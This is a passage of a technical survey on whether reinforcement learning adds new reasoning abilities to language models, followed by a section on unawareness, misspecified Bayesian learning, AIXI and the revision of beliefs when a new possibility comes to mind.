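They conclude that training expands what an agent can do on tasks that need searches in sequence. The counts don't support limiting the effect to those tasks, because training gained 5 problems and lost 1 on each type of retrieval. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split of at least 5 to 1 in favour of training would occur 11 per cent of the time. The combined split is 10 to 2, and one at least that favourable would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. That is fair evidence that training raised the number of problems solved within 64 attempts. The maths row shows how many problems can switch between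 solved and unsolved when the training contained no maths.

The larger difficulty is defining what a model "can do". Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Any model that gives every token some probability would eventually write the correct answer to every question, so under this definition training cannot add any capability. The experiment, however, used 64 attempts. If the base model would solve a question once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 73 per cent chance of failing all 64, and the table would then count the question as one it cannot solve.

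The results differ from the pattern in maths. On questions that need searches in sequence, the base model solved slightly more with one attempt (36 per cent against 34), and the model trained with reinforcement learning moved ahead only after about four. One possible reason is that this training had not reduced variety. In 64 attempts, the reinforcement-trained model used an average of 45.5 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40.1 for the base model. A third model, which had learned by imitating expert searches on the same 200 questions, used only 14.7. It failed on 7 of the sequential questions that the base model could solve and solved 3 that the base model could not. The researchers attribute the gain from reinforcement learning to reweighting the base model's existing strategies.

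They also gave the agent a bonus for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved. With that bonus, the agent gained 4 sequential questions and lost 3, so rewarding new searches did not bring more new solutions.

### Rewarding partial success

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, started from problems that the base model never solved. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colours on a tape, and invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen. One family of puzzles asks for a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A model with 4 billion parameters tried each of the 100 test puzzles 128 times. All 12,800 attempts failed, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

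Training with a reward only for fully correct programs got nowhere, as the sceptical argument predicts. The researchers then trained in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test cases that a program handled correctly. A program could earn part of the reward without solving the puzzle. Complete solutions remained very rare, at under 1 per cent.
2. The reward then changed to 1 for a fully correct program and 0 for anything else. For about 450 steps almost nothing happened. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

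The first stage rewarded the model before its first complete success, providing the reward that sceptics say is missing. After this stage, the model produced complete solutions rarely, but often enough for ordinary training to reinforce them. Every stage reinforced only what the model sampled, but by the second stage the samples came from a different model, so the base model's failures no longer limited what training could reinforce.

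Partial credit does not always help. On a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles, the partial reward rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a complete solution. A program can pass many test cases without using the correct method, so improving its score does not necessarily bring it closer to a solution.

Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles were of the right kind. The model mastered the target family after practising on puzzles about matching colour patterns, but not after practising on puzzles of about the same difficulty that involved comparing numbers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the colour puzzles worked because they also involved detecting patterns.

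They also tested how far learned skills transfer, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on individual features such as moving boxes or gravity, a model wrote correct programs for 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none before training. But it still solved almost none of the problems that called for a different kind of solution, such as those involving motion that repeats perfectly.

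### Compressed steps in a rewrite grammar

With an ordinary language model, nobody can check whether a strategy was somewhere in the pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on a small grammar they built. The grammar has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one or more longer strings. A contraction reverses an expansion by replacing the string with its letter. For example, if *b* expands to *dff*, then *dff* contracts to *b*.

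In pretraining, the model saw only random chains of single expansions and contractions. Its later task was to reduce a long word to a given letter. It received a reward of 1 if it wrote its steps in the required format and ended with that letter, whether or not the steps in between were valid.

Answers could be at most 256 tokens. At the easiest level, a solution made of single contractions fits. Each higher level needs one more contraction, so the model can solve the harder problems only by shortening the solution. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved before reinforcement learning, out of 16 at each level.

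| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All 80 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.3 |
| 256 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| 1,024 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |

After training with GRPO, the model solved problems at the two highest levels within 16 attempts. Because the grammar is fully known, the researchers could check every step. They found two kinds of valid shortcut that never appear in the pretraining data:

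- A macro contraction does several successive contractions at once. If *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* contracts to *a*, the model can go straight from *bae* to *a* without writing *bc*.
- A parallel contraction does separate contractions at the same time. If *dff* contracts to *b* and *ae* to *c*, the model can go from *dffae* to *bc* in one step.

Early in training, the model mainly became better at single contractions. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single contractions by about step 12,500. Parallel contractions increased later. By the end, most of the macros the model used had already appeared earlier in training, so it had built up a stock of reusable steps, much like an agent's learned skills.

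The researchers compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers in the same way but trains the model to reproduce only the successful ones. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. The resulting model also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid, so the amount of experimentation doesn't explain the difference between the models.

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by what each method does with failures. Suppose a group has $G$ answers, of which $n$ succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO makes the step more common or less common according to the sign of

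$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The expression is ½ − 1, which is negative, so GRPO makes the shortcut rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the successes, half of which contain the shortcut. With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would push the model in the same direction. They differ because rejection fine-tuning repeatedly trains the model to copy small batches of successful answers, including their mistakes.

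Pretraining also mattered, since models that had rarely seen several contractions in a row never reliably developed macros. A control model whose pretraining data had about as many contractions as a successful model's, but more of them isolated, did little better than those models. Training could compress a sequence of steps into one, but only if the model had seen enough such sequences in pretraining.

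The grammar results are the clearest evidence against the strong sceptical conclusion, although the token limit affects how to read them. The base model scored zero at levels 4 and 5, which shows that it could not find short solutions. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of the same problems one contraction at a time. Training added a shorter method built from steps the base model could already perform.

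A second experiment tested whether such shortcuts work as general rules. The task was to simplify logic circuits, using a language model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the operations' names with meaningless tokens, taught the model to remove one operation at a time, and then used GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens. On circuits too long for the one-at-a-time method, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing difficulty levels, with 16 attempts each. Before GRPO, it had rarely solved any of them even in 1,024 attempts. Every solution was valid at every step.

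The model learned one shortcut that reduces $X\oplus(Y\oplus Y)$ to $X$, where $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both", so $Y\oplus Y$ is always false. It applied this rule correctly in all 20 relevant test circuits, each with different variables. It also correctly reduced $X\lor(Y\oplus Y)$ to $X$ in 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required that rule. Both rules remove a part that is always false. No part of $(X\land Y)\lor X$ has a fixed value, although it also equals $X$, and the model did not make this reduction in any of the 11 circuits where it would have helped.

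## Unawareness: possibilities the agent cannot express

A base model that fails to write a correct proof in a million attempts still gives that proof some probability, which training can raise. An agent that is unaware of a possibility assigns it no probability, not even zero. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes this as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, make the idea exact by treating the statement that describes the possibility as neither true nor false in the states of the world that the agent considers. The driver who has never heard of the new railway station has no belief about whether she could take a train.

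### Four states of mind about one possibility

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist in Australia who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or keep uprooting it by hand. The moth might also eat native plants, and she could be in any of four states of mind about that possibility.

She may give a low probability, say 1 per cent, to the moth eating native plants, but evidence can then change her mind. If damage to these plants is 50 times as likely when the moth eats them as when it doesn't, a report of damage raises the probability to 34 per cent. Testing the moth on native seedlings in a cage may be worthwhile.

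If she gives it a probability of zero, the same report leaves it at zero, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior and any multiple of zero is zero. She still understands the possibility, since she can describe it and would bet against it at any odds.

Under ambiguity, she has the possibility in mind but can say only that its probability is between 1 and 30 per cent. The report would raise that range to between 34 and 96 per cent. She can't calculate a single expected result, but she can prepare for the worst case or order the cage test.

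In Steele and Stefánsson's story, she is unaware. She has considered whether the moth will eat the cactus, but native plants haven't crossed her mind, so she has no probability to update and no reason to order the test. If she sees the report, she will blame the damage on something she already has in mind, such as hail, unless the report makes her think of the moth.

Zero probability and unawareness can produce the same behaviour, since she doesn't order the test in either case. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (Belardinelli and Schipper, 2023) includes a fictional dinner at which an economist proposes a way to detect unawareness. The experimenter offers contracts that differ only in what they pay if the moth eats native plants and what they pay if it doesn't. Someone who is sure that it doesn't will value the second payment highly. If neither payment affects her choice, she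 must be unaware of the possibility. But reading the contract may make her aware of it. The economist replies that people often make choices without foreseeing everything the results depend on.

In Steele and Stefánsson's broad use of the term, an agent is "aware" of a possibility if she could take it into account without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. A driver who knows about the train but has forgotten it this morning is therefore unaware of it, though a reminder would make her aware again. Early industrialists had no concept of a global greenhouse effect and needed new science to become aware of it.

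An agent can also suspect that something is missing without knowing what. De Canson, in *On Algebra Relativisation*, discusses a filmgoer who can name only two genres, thrillers and comedies. If the model of her beliefs includes only those two, their probabilities add up to 1, and she ought to bet her life that tonight's film is one or the other. She would refuse, because she thinks there could be a genre she can't name. A catch-all, the hypothesis that something not on the list is true, can represent her suspicion. A standard Bayesian learner has no catch-all, so it divides all its probability among the hypotheses it has.

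### Certainty about a false hypothesis

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.6, and starts with even odds between them. The coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = ½. A head and a tail together multiply them by 1.5, so after 50 heads and 50 tails the odds are $1.5^{50}$, or about 640 million to one in favour of 0.6.

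The learner becomes practically certain of a false hypothesis even though the tosses are typical of a fair coin. Bayes's rule compares the hypotheses only with one another, and 0.2 fits the results far worse than 0.6. Someone who checked 0.6 on its own would soon be suspicious, because if it were true, 1,000 tosses would produce 500 heads or fewer only about once in ten billion times. Such a check can reveal that something is wrong with the list, but it isn't part of Bayesian updating, and it doesn't supply the missing hypothesis.

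The learner settles on the hypothesis nearest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the section on regret. The divergence of the fair coin from the 0.6 hypothesis is 0.020, and from the 0.2 hypothesis 0.223. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which for a finite list are those with the smallest divergence. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that the posterior also concentrates near the closest hypotheses in much larger classes.

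The set can contain more than one hypothesis, and Berk showed that the posterior then need not converge. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner's only two hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6. Both are equally far from the truth, and the odds between them depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which wanders without limit. After 10,000 tosses the size of this difference is typically around 100, which gives odds of about $4\times10^{17}$ to one for whichever hypothesis is ahead. The learner will keep switching forever between being almost certain of one hypothesis and almost certain of the other, at longer and longer intervals.

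Exploration can't correct this kind of error. Suppose each head pays 1 and the learner could instead take a sure 0.55 a round. Once it is convinced that the coin pays 0.6 on average, it tosses the coin forever and earns an average of 0.05 a round less than the sure payment. A greedy learner gets stuck because it has too few results from the option it neglects, but this learner is wrong about the option it keeps choosing, and each new result makes it more confident on average. A learner that simply recorded the coin's average payout would discover the mistake.

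Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that a learner can do better by updating less. After each observation, it moves only a fraction $\gamma_n$ of the way from its present belief to the Bayesian posterior, and the fraction shrinks over time, for example as $1/n$. On the fair coin, the probability it assigns to 0.6 approaches ¾, so its forecast probability of heads approaches ¼ × 0.2 + ¾ × 0.6 = 0.5. From a belief of ¾, a full Bayesian update would raise this probability to 0.9 after a head and lower it to 0.6 after a tail. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the small steps cancel on average and the belief stays near ¾.

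The slow learner predicts the coin correctly but still doesn't have the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Its method works here because 0.5 lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If the coin's true bias were 0.8, no mixture of the two hypotheses would match it, and the learner could do no better than settle on 0.6.

### The impossibility theorem

In the coin example, someone who knows about the missing hypothesis describes the learner from outside. Economists and logicians wanted a single model that contains the world, what the agent knows about it, and what the agent is unaware of. They usually start with a set $\Omega$ of possible states. An event is the set of states in which some statement is true. $K(E)$ is the set of states in which the agent knows event $E$, $U(E)$ is the set in which it is unaware of $E$, and $\neg E$ is the set of states outside $E$.

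Dekel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story. A dog barks if a man breaks in, and a cat howls if another dog does. If Watson hears either, he draws the right conclusion. On a quiet night he misses the significance of the silence and still considers it possible that a man broke in, that a dog did, or that neither did. He doesn't know that a man broke in, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it, so he seems to be unaware of that possibility. But this happens only on quiet nights, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same event as "neither a man nor a dog broke in", and by the same test Watson is aware of that event. The test therefore implies, absurdly, that he is aware that he is unaware of a human intruder.

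To exclude such cases, Dekel and colleagues require three conditions for every event $E$:

1. Plausibility: an agent that is unaware of $E$ doesn't know $E$ and doesn't know that it doesn't know $E$. In symbols, $U(E)\subseteq\neg K(E)\cap\neg K\neg K(E)$.
2. KU introspection: the agent never knows that it is unaware of $E$, so $KU(E)=\varnothing$.
3. AU introspection: an agent that is unaware of $E$ is also unaware of being unaware of it, so $U(E)\subseteq UU(E)$.

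An agent that meets these conditions may still know that it is unaware of something, as long as it doesn't know what. Now add necessitation, the assumption that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state, or $K(\Omega)=\Omega$. Then

$$U(E)\subseteq UU(E)\subseteq\neg K\neg KU(E)=\neg K(\Omega)=\varnothing$$

The chain begins with AU introspection and then applies plausibility to the event $U(E)$. By KU introspection, $KU(E)$ is empty, so $\neg KU(E)$ is the whole of $\Omega$. Necessitation gives the last step, so there is no state in which the agent is unaware of any event.

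Suppose the conservationist is unaware that the moth might eat native plants. Then she doesn't know she is unaware of this, and she doesn't know that fact either. By KU introspection, the fact that she doesn't know she is unaware holds in every state. In this kind of model, all facts that hold in every state are the same event, so she also doesn't know that a moth is a moth.

Necessitation is a strong assumption, but weaker ones lead to almost the same result. Suppose an agent that is aware of $E$ at least knows obvious truths about it, such as "if $E$, then $E$". Dekel and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, an agent that is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

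They trace the problem to two assumptions. The first, "real states", is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The second, "event sufficiency", is that if two statements are true in exactly the same states, the agent knows both or neither, and is aware of both or neither.

### Ways around the theorem

One solution is to record awareness separately, sentence by sentence. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) presents several logics, the second of which requires an agent to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Schipper explains that later versions attach to each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. The agent implicitly knows the sentences that are true in all the states it can't rule out, but explicitly knows only the ones that are also on its list. The conservationist's list contains "the moth eats the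 cactus or it doesn't" but no sentence about native plants. The cactus sentence and "the moth eats native plants or it doesn't" are both true in every state, but she explicitly knows only the first, so the model gives up event sufficiency.

Its drawback is the notion of implicit knowledge, which Schipper compares to Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is not aware of it. The model is also hard to interpret as the agent's own view, since showing it to the conservationist would make her aware of the danger to native plants. Belardinelli and Schipper's fictional computer scientist answers that a system's designer may well need to describe what the system knows implicitly, and doesn't need the system to read the description.

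Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, give up real states instead. Their model has many state spaces, arranged in a lattice from the poorest vocabulary to the richest. In the conservationist's case, the richest space has four states, which specify whether the moth eats the cactus and whether it eats native plants. Below it is a space with two states, which specify only whether the moth eats the cactus. Whichever of the four states is actual, she considers possible only states in the smaller space, where "the moth eats native plants" is neither true nor false.

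This model satisfies all three conditions. The derivation fails because the negation of an event now includes only the other states in which the event can be described. "She doesn't know that she is unaware of the danger to native plants" is true in every state that has the vocabulary for it, but it is no longer the same event as "a moth is a moth", so she can know the second without knowing the first.

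The lattice also describes what agents think about each other's awareness. Heifetz and colleagues consider the owner of a firm worth 100 a share, who knows that a lawsuit might reduce its value but is unaware of an innovation that might increase it. A potential buyer is aware of the innovation but not the lawsuit. At a price of 100, each may think the other is making a mistake. Classic theorems rule out trade based only on differences in information, but in this model rational agents can trade because their awareness differs.

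Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, keep the ordinary state space and instead reject the assumption that the three conditions hold in every state. They argue that the conditions may fail in states that a model includes only to represent what an agent considers possible. They construct a three-state example with one state in which the conditions hold and the agent is unaware of something.

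They also prove a new impossibility result that needs only one state. Suppose that an agent aware of "not $p$" is aware of $p$, and that an agent aware of "$p$ and $q$" is aware of both parts. If the agent is aware of some event $E$, it is also aware of the tautology, because $E$ is the same event as "$E$ and a tautology". The tautology is the negation of a contradiction, so the agent is aware of the contradiction too. But a contradiction is the same event as "a contradiction and $F$" for any $F$, so the agent is aware of every event.

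Fritz and Lederman reply that "aware" can mean attending to something, having the concepts for it, or being able to process it, and that in at least some of these senses an agent can be aware of a conjunction without being aware of its parts. This is harder to maintain when "aware" means having the concepts, the sense usually relevant to a missing option. Anyone who can think that the moth eats the cactus and native plants can think that it eats native plants.

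*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) describes the world at different levels of detail, much as the lattice does, but avoids the 1998 result by slightly weakening one of its axioms. Researchers who design learning agents can keep two descriptions, one of the true task and one for the agent. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) give the agent a shorter list of variables and actions than the true task has.

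### A class that contains every computable world

The learner with two hypotheses had an obviously inadequate list, and its designer could have included more biases. Taken to its limit, this reply recommends a class so large that the truth can't be missing. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known such class in the 1960s. Each hypothesis $\nu$ is, roughly, a program that computes the probability of every possible sequence of observations $x$, and the learner combines them in the prior

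$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu 2^{-\ell(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

where $\ell(\nu)$ is the program's length in bits. A program that is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

A learner with this prior would eventually stop believing that the fair coin has a bias of 0.6. Suppose the program for a fair coin were 100 bits longer than the one for 0.6, making its prior probability $2^{100}$ times smaller. Each toss adds an average of 0.020 units of evidence for the fair coin, so the two programs would become equally probable after about 3,400 tosses. More generally, if some program computes the true probabilities, the learner's predictions converge to them.

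AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an agent that acts on this prior. The programs now compute how the world responds to actions, and AIXI follows the policy

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}}=\arg\max_\pi\sum_\nu 2^{-\ell(\nu)}\,V_\nu^\pi$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$. It is the agent from the section on delayed effects that treats its beliefs as part of the state, with every computable world in its prior. Some of those worlds contain a railway station near the driver's house, so AIXI gives the station some probability before anything has suggested that it exists. AIXI's basic actions are still a fixed list, but taking the train can be a long sequence of them.

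### Objections to the universal class

AIXI cannot be computed, because calculating its prior exactly would require determining which programs ever produce an output, and no program can do that in general. A practical approximation has to limit the programs' length and running time. Even a limit of 100 bits allows around $10^{30}$ programs, and the true hypothesis may need a longer one. If so, the approximation cannot express the true hypothesis, just like the learner that had only 0.2 and 0.6.

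More computing power alone would not solve this. For any program that predicts a sequence of bits, there is a sequence whose next bit is always the one the program gives a lower probability. Another program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction, so the sequence is computable, yet the predictor never learns it. A learner that can learn every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable.

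AIXI is therefore not in its own hypothesis class. If two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each is part of the other's world. Neither world is computable, so neither agent has a true hypothesis about its opponent, and the convergence result does not apply.

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described in 2015, offer a solution to this problem. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above $p$, even if the program itself consults the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some queries at random. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes half the time and no half the time, so the program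 outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½. At exactly the threshold, either answer is allowed.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this device in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They defined the class of all worlds that a program with access to a reflective oracle can simulate, and proved that it contains the ideal Bayesian agents for that same class, so these agents can have true hypotheses about each other. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. An approximation can eventually settle on the right answers, but there is no point at which we can tell from its output that it has.

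Another objection is that program length depends on the programming language, or in the theory's terms, on the choice of universal machine. In prediction, this choice only delays learning, but Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that it can prevent learning altogether for an agent that must act to get evidence.

An agent of this kind presses the untested blue button only if it gives the good world a probability above 0.9. If the program for the world where blue breaks the machine is so short in AIXI's language that it gets 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI keeps pressing red. Pressing red never changes those odds, so AIXI never presses blue. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy there is a language that makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some small chosen level. A universal class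 therefore ensures that AIXI can represent the good world, but not that it will find out whether that world is the real one.

Demski and Garrabrant object in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI is outside its world and exchanges only actions and observations with it. A real agent is part of the world and smaller than it, so it can't hold a fully detailed model of the whole world, particularly since that model would have to include the agent and the model itself.

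Even with a large hypothesis class, an embedded agent in practice has to use coarse hypotheses, such as a road map with no parked cars on it. The agent might well be able to write down a short program that states the laws of a very large world without listing every detail. But to get exact predictions from that program, it would generally have to simulate a world that contains the computer running the simulation. The coarse hypotheses are false in detail, so the agent has to choose among them knowing that none of them is exactly true.

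## Revising beliefs when a new possibility comes to mind

An agent with an incomplete list of hypotheses may later think of one that was missing. The conservationist from the last section might read a report of damaged native plants and realise for the first time that her moth could be eating them. She then has to decide how probable this is and whether it should change her other beliefs. Philosophers and economists call becoming aware of a new possibility "awareness growth".

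### Why conditioning is not enough

When a Bayesian agent learns $E$, it changes its probability for a hypothesis $H$ to $P(H\,\&\,E)/P(E)$. The numerator requires an earlier opinion about $H$, and the conservationist had none, not even a probability of zero. Conditioning also only rules possibilities out, so it cannot represent awareness growth, which adds them.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two ways of adding new possibilities, expansion and refinement. Suppose a filmgoer knows that tonight's film is in French or German and thinks it must be a thriller or a comedy, which gives her four combinations. Realising that it could also be a drama is an expansion, because it adds two combinations outside the original four. Realising instead that the dialogue could be easy or difficult to follow is a refinement, because it splits each of the four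 in two, adding detail without adding a rival to the old possibilities.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models how discovering a new consequence or a new act changes the set of possible states. A state specifies the consequence that each available act would have, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence adds five states to the original four. Columbus made this kind of discovery when he reached a continent that he could not have listed among the possible results of his voyage. Discovering a third act, such as a newly invented way to travel, instead splits each of the original four states in two, according to which consequence the new act would have, for a total of eight.

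### Keeping the old ratios

Suppose the filmgoer gives a thriller a probability of 0.6 and a comedy 0.4. She then thinks of drama and gives it 0.25, so the other two must now add up to 0.75. Karni and Vierø's rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, takes the 0.25 from the old possibilities in proportion. Thriller falls to 0.45 and comedy to 0.30, and the ratio between them is still 3 to 2. In general, for any two mutually exclusive possibilities $A$ and $B$ that the agent already had in mind and gave some probability,

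$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

where $P$ is the agent's probability before its awareness grows and $P^+$ its probability afterwards. Conditioning reverses the change: if the filmgoer later learns that the film isn't a drama, 0.45 and 0.30 go back to 0.6 and 0.4.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from an agent's choices. Their central axiom, which Steele and Stefánsson call "awareness consistency", is that thinking of a new possibility doesn't change the agent's preferences about the old ones. Before she thinks of drama, the filmgoer is indifferent between a bet that pays 2 if the film is a thriller and one that pays 3 if it is a comedy, since each is worth 1.2. Neither bet pays anything if the film is a drama, so by the axiom she stays indifferent. Then $2P^+(\text{thriller})=3P^+(\text{comedy})$, so the two probabilities keep their old ratio. Under a further axiom, invariant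 risk preferences, her ranking of lotteries with known odds doesn't change either, so the payoffs keep their relative worth to her.

The rule is stricter for refinement. If she starts to distinguish easy from difficult dialogue, thriller and comedy still cover every case, so a fixed ratio keeps their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. She can choose only how to divide each probability between easy and difficult dialogue.

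Karni and Vierø apply the same rule to possibilities that people had in mind but dismissed. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the fever but did not conceive that the bowls contributed to the fever. Unlike conditioning, reverse Bayesianism lets the probability of that link rise from zero, while the probabilities of everything the doctors had considered possible fall by the same proportion.

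The rule does not determine the 0.25 assigned to drama. If the filmgoer gave drama 0.01, the other two would become 0.594 and 0.396, and if she gave it 0.90, they would become 0.06 and 0.04. Both revisions keep the ratio at 3 to 2. An agent could therefore follow the rule and still assign every new possibility far too much probability, or too little.

### When the new idea favours one of the old ones

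Steele and Stefánsson argue that the ratio between the probabilities of the old possibilities should sometimes change. In one of their examples, the filmgoer realises that the film's dialogue may be easy or difficult. She expects it to be easy because she already considers the cinema's owner simple-minded, and she associates easy dialogue with thrillers. Suppose she gives easy dialogue a probability of 0.9, and a thriller 0.8 if the dialogue is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. Her probability for a thriller then rises from 0.6 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The ratio of thriller to comedy has changed from 3:2 to 3:1, and she doesn't seem to have done anything irrational.

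Expansion can also change how likely existing possibilities are relative to each other. A man's partner says she will be working late, but he sees her enter his best friend's house and concludes that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning his surprise birthday party, which hadn't occurred to him. An affair becomes less likely relative to an innocent friendship, because planning a party would explain the visit and fits a friendship better than an affair.

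A defender of the rule can answer that the filmgoer's reasoning was merely sloppy, because she knew about the owner all along and so should have expected a thriller from the start. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she had most of what she needed for the inference but lacked the link between the owner and the genre, which her new awareness supplied.

Another answer is that "the film is a thriller" means something different once she distinguishes levels of dialogue, so the rule never applied to it. But if every new idea changes the meaning of all the old statements, there are no old ratios left to preserve, and the rule has no content.

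Perhaps, instead, her awareness first grows without changing the ratio, and she then learns something that changes it. Steele and Stefánsson object that she receives no evidence after the idea occurs to her, so the supposed learning has no cause. Even if one accepts this division into two events, the rule governs only the momentary state between them and does little to constrain the beliefs she ends up with.

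### The coin and the flat

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a different problem. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. Then you become aware that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead.

Heads and tails are mutually exclusive, so by reverse Bayesianism they must stay equal, at 0.5 each. Heads and the lion are also mutually exclusive, so the lion must stay at 0.5 too. The lion then has the whole probability of tails, which leaves none for Stonehenge. Under this rule, you can think of the new design only if you are certain it won't come up. The sensible revision keeps heads and tails equal and takes Stonehenge's probability only from the lion's.

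Mahtani uses a second story to show that the rule can't be repaired by saying which pairs should keep their ratio. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. It seems natural to lower the probabilities for Bob and the landlord equally, which makes it more likely than before that the singer is a tenant. The 0.2 for the new possibility in the table is only an illustration.

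| | Before | After a sensible revision |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |
| Flat | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |

Both stories have the same starting probabilities and the same logical relations. Stonehenge is a way of landing tails, just as the other tenant is a way for the singer to be a tenant. A rule that depends only on those probabilities and relations must treat the cases alike, so it will give the wrong answer in one of them.

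Mahtani concludes that the agent's earlier state contained more than its conscious probabilities. If you learned outright that the singer was another tenant, you would be mildly surprised on a first visit to what looks like communal housing, but astonished in the small flat of two close friends who tell you everything. You hadn't considered the possibility in either case, so she explains the difference by an unconscious attitude towards it. If that attitude amounts to a probability and some evidence prompted the new thought, ordinary conditioning can account for the revision after all.

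This is plausible for things that have slipped someone's mind. Mahtani doesn't claim that it works for radically new concepts. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, presumably had no hidden opinion about special relativity. It also doesn't help a program whose only beliefs are the numbers attached to its list of hypotheses.

### What is left of the rule

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson keep a restricted version. Let $T$ be the statement that one of the old possibilities is true, such as "the film is a thriller or a comedy". The ratio of $A$ to $B$ stays the same if two conditions hold:

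1. The new possibilities don't favour $A$ over $B$ or $B$ over $A$.
2. Given $T$, the agent's probabilities for $A$ and $B$ are what they were before: $P^+(A\mid T)=P(A)$ and $P^+(B\mid T)=P(B)$.

The filmgoer who thinks of drama meets both conditions. Her new probability for $T$ is 0.75, so thriller gets 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 and comedy gets 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. The surprise party fails the first condition because it favours friendship over an affair. The coin fails the second because, given that it shows either heads or a lion, the table now gives the lion a probability of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, down from 0.5.

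An earlier draft omitted the second condition, and Mahtani's coin was a counterexample to that version. With the condition added, the rule has no counterexamples, because its conclusion follows from its conditions by arithmetic. Steele and Stefánsson accept that this keeps it from being a substantive norm. An agent still has to judge for itself whether its old conditional probabilities hold, which is most of what the rule was meant to settle. They doubt that any general rule of this conservative kind exists, since a new idea can change how any of the old ones relate to each other. Shifting probability in proportion still makes sense when the new possibility doesn't affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

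### A hypothesis for everything else

The filmgoer could have drawn drama's probability from a reserve if she had set one aside. Suppose she had started with 0.45 for a thriller, 0.30 for a comedy and 0.25 for a catch-all, "something else". When she thinks of drama, she can divide the 0.25 into, say, 0.15 for drama and 0.10 for whatever remains. She is then refining a possibility she already had instead of expanding the set, so thriller and comedy can keep their probabilities.

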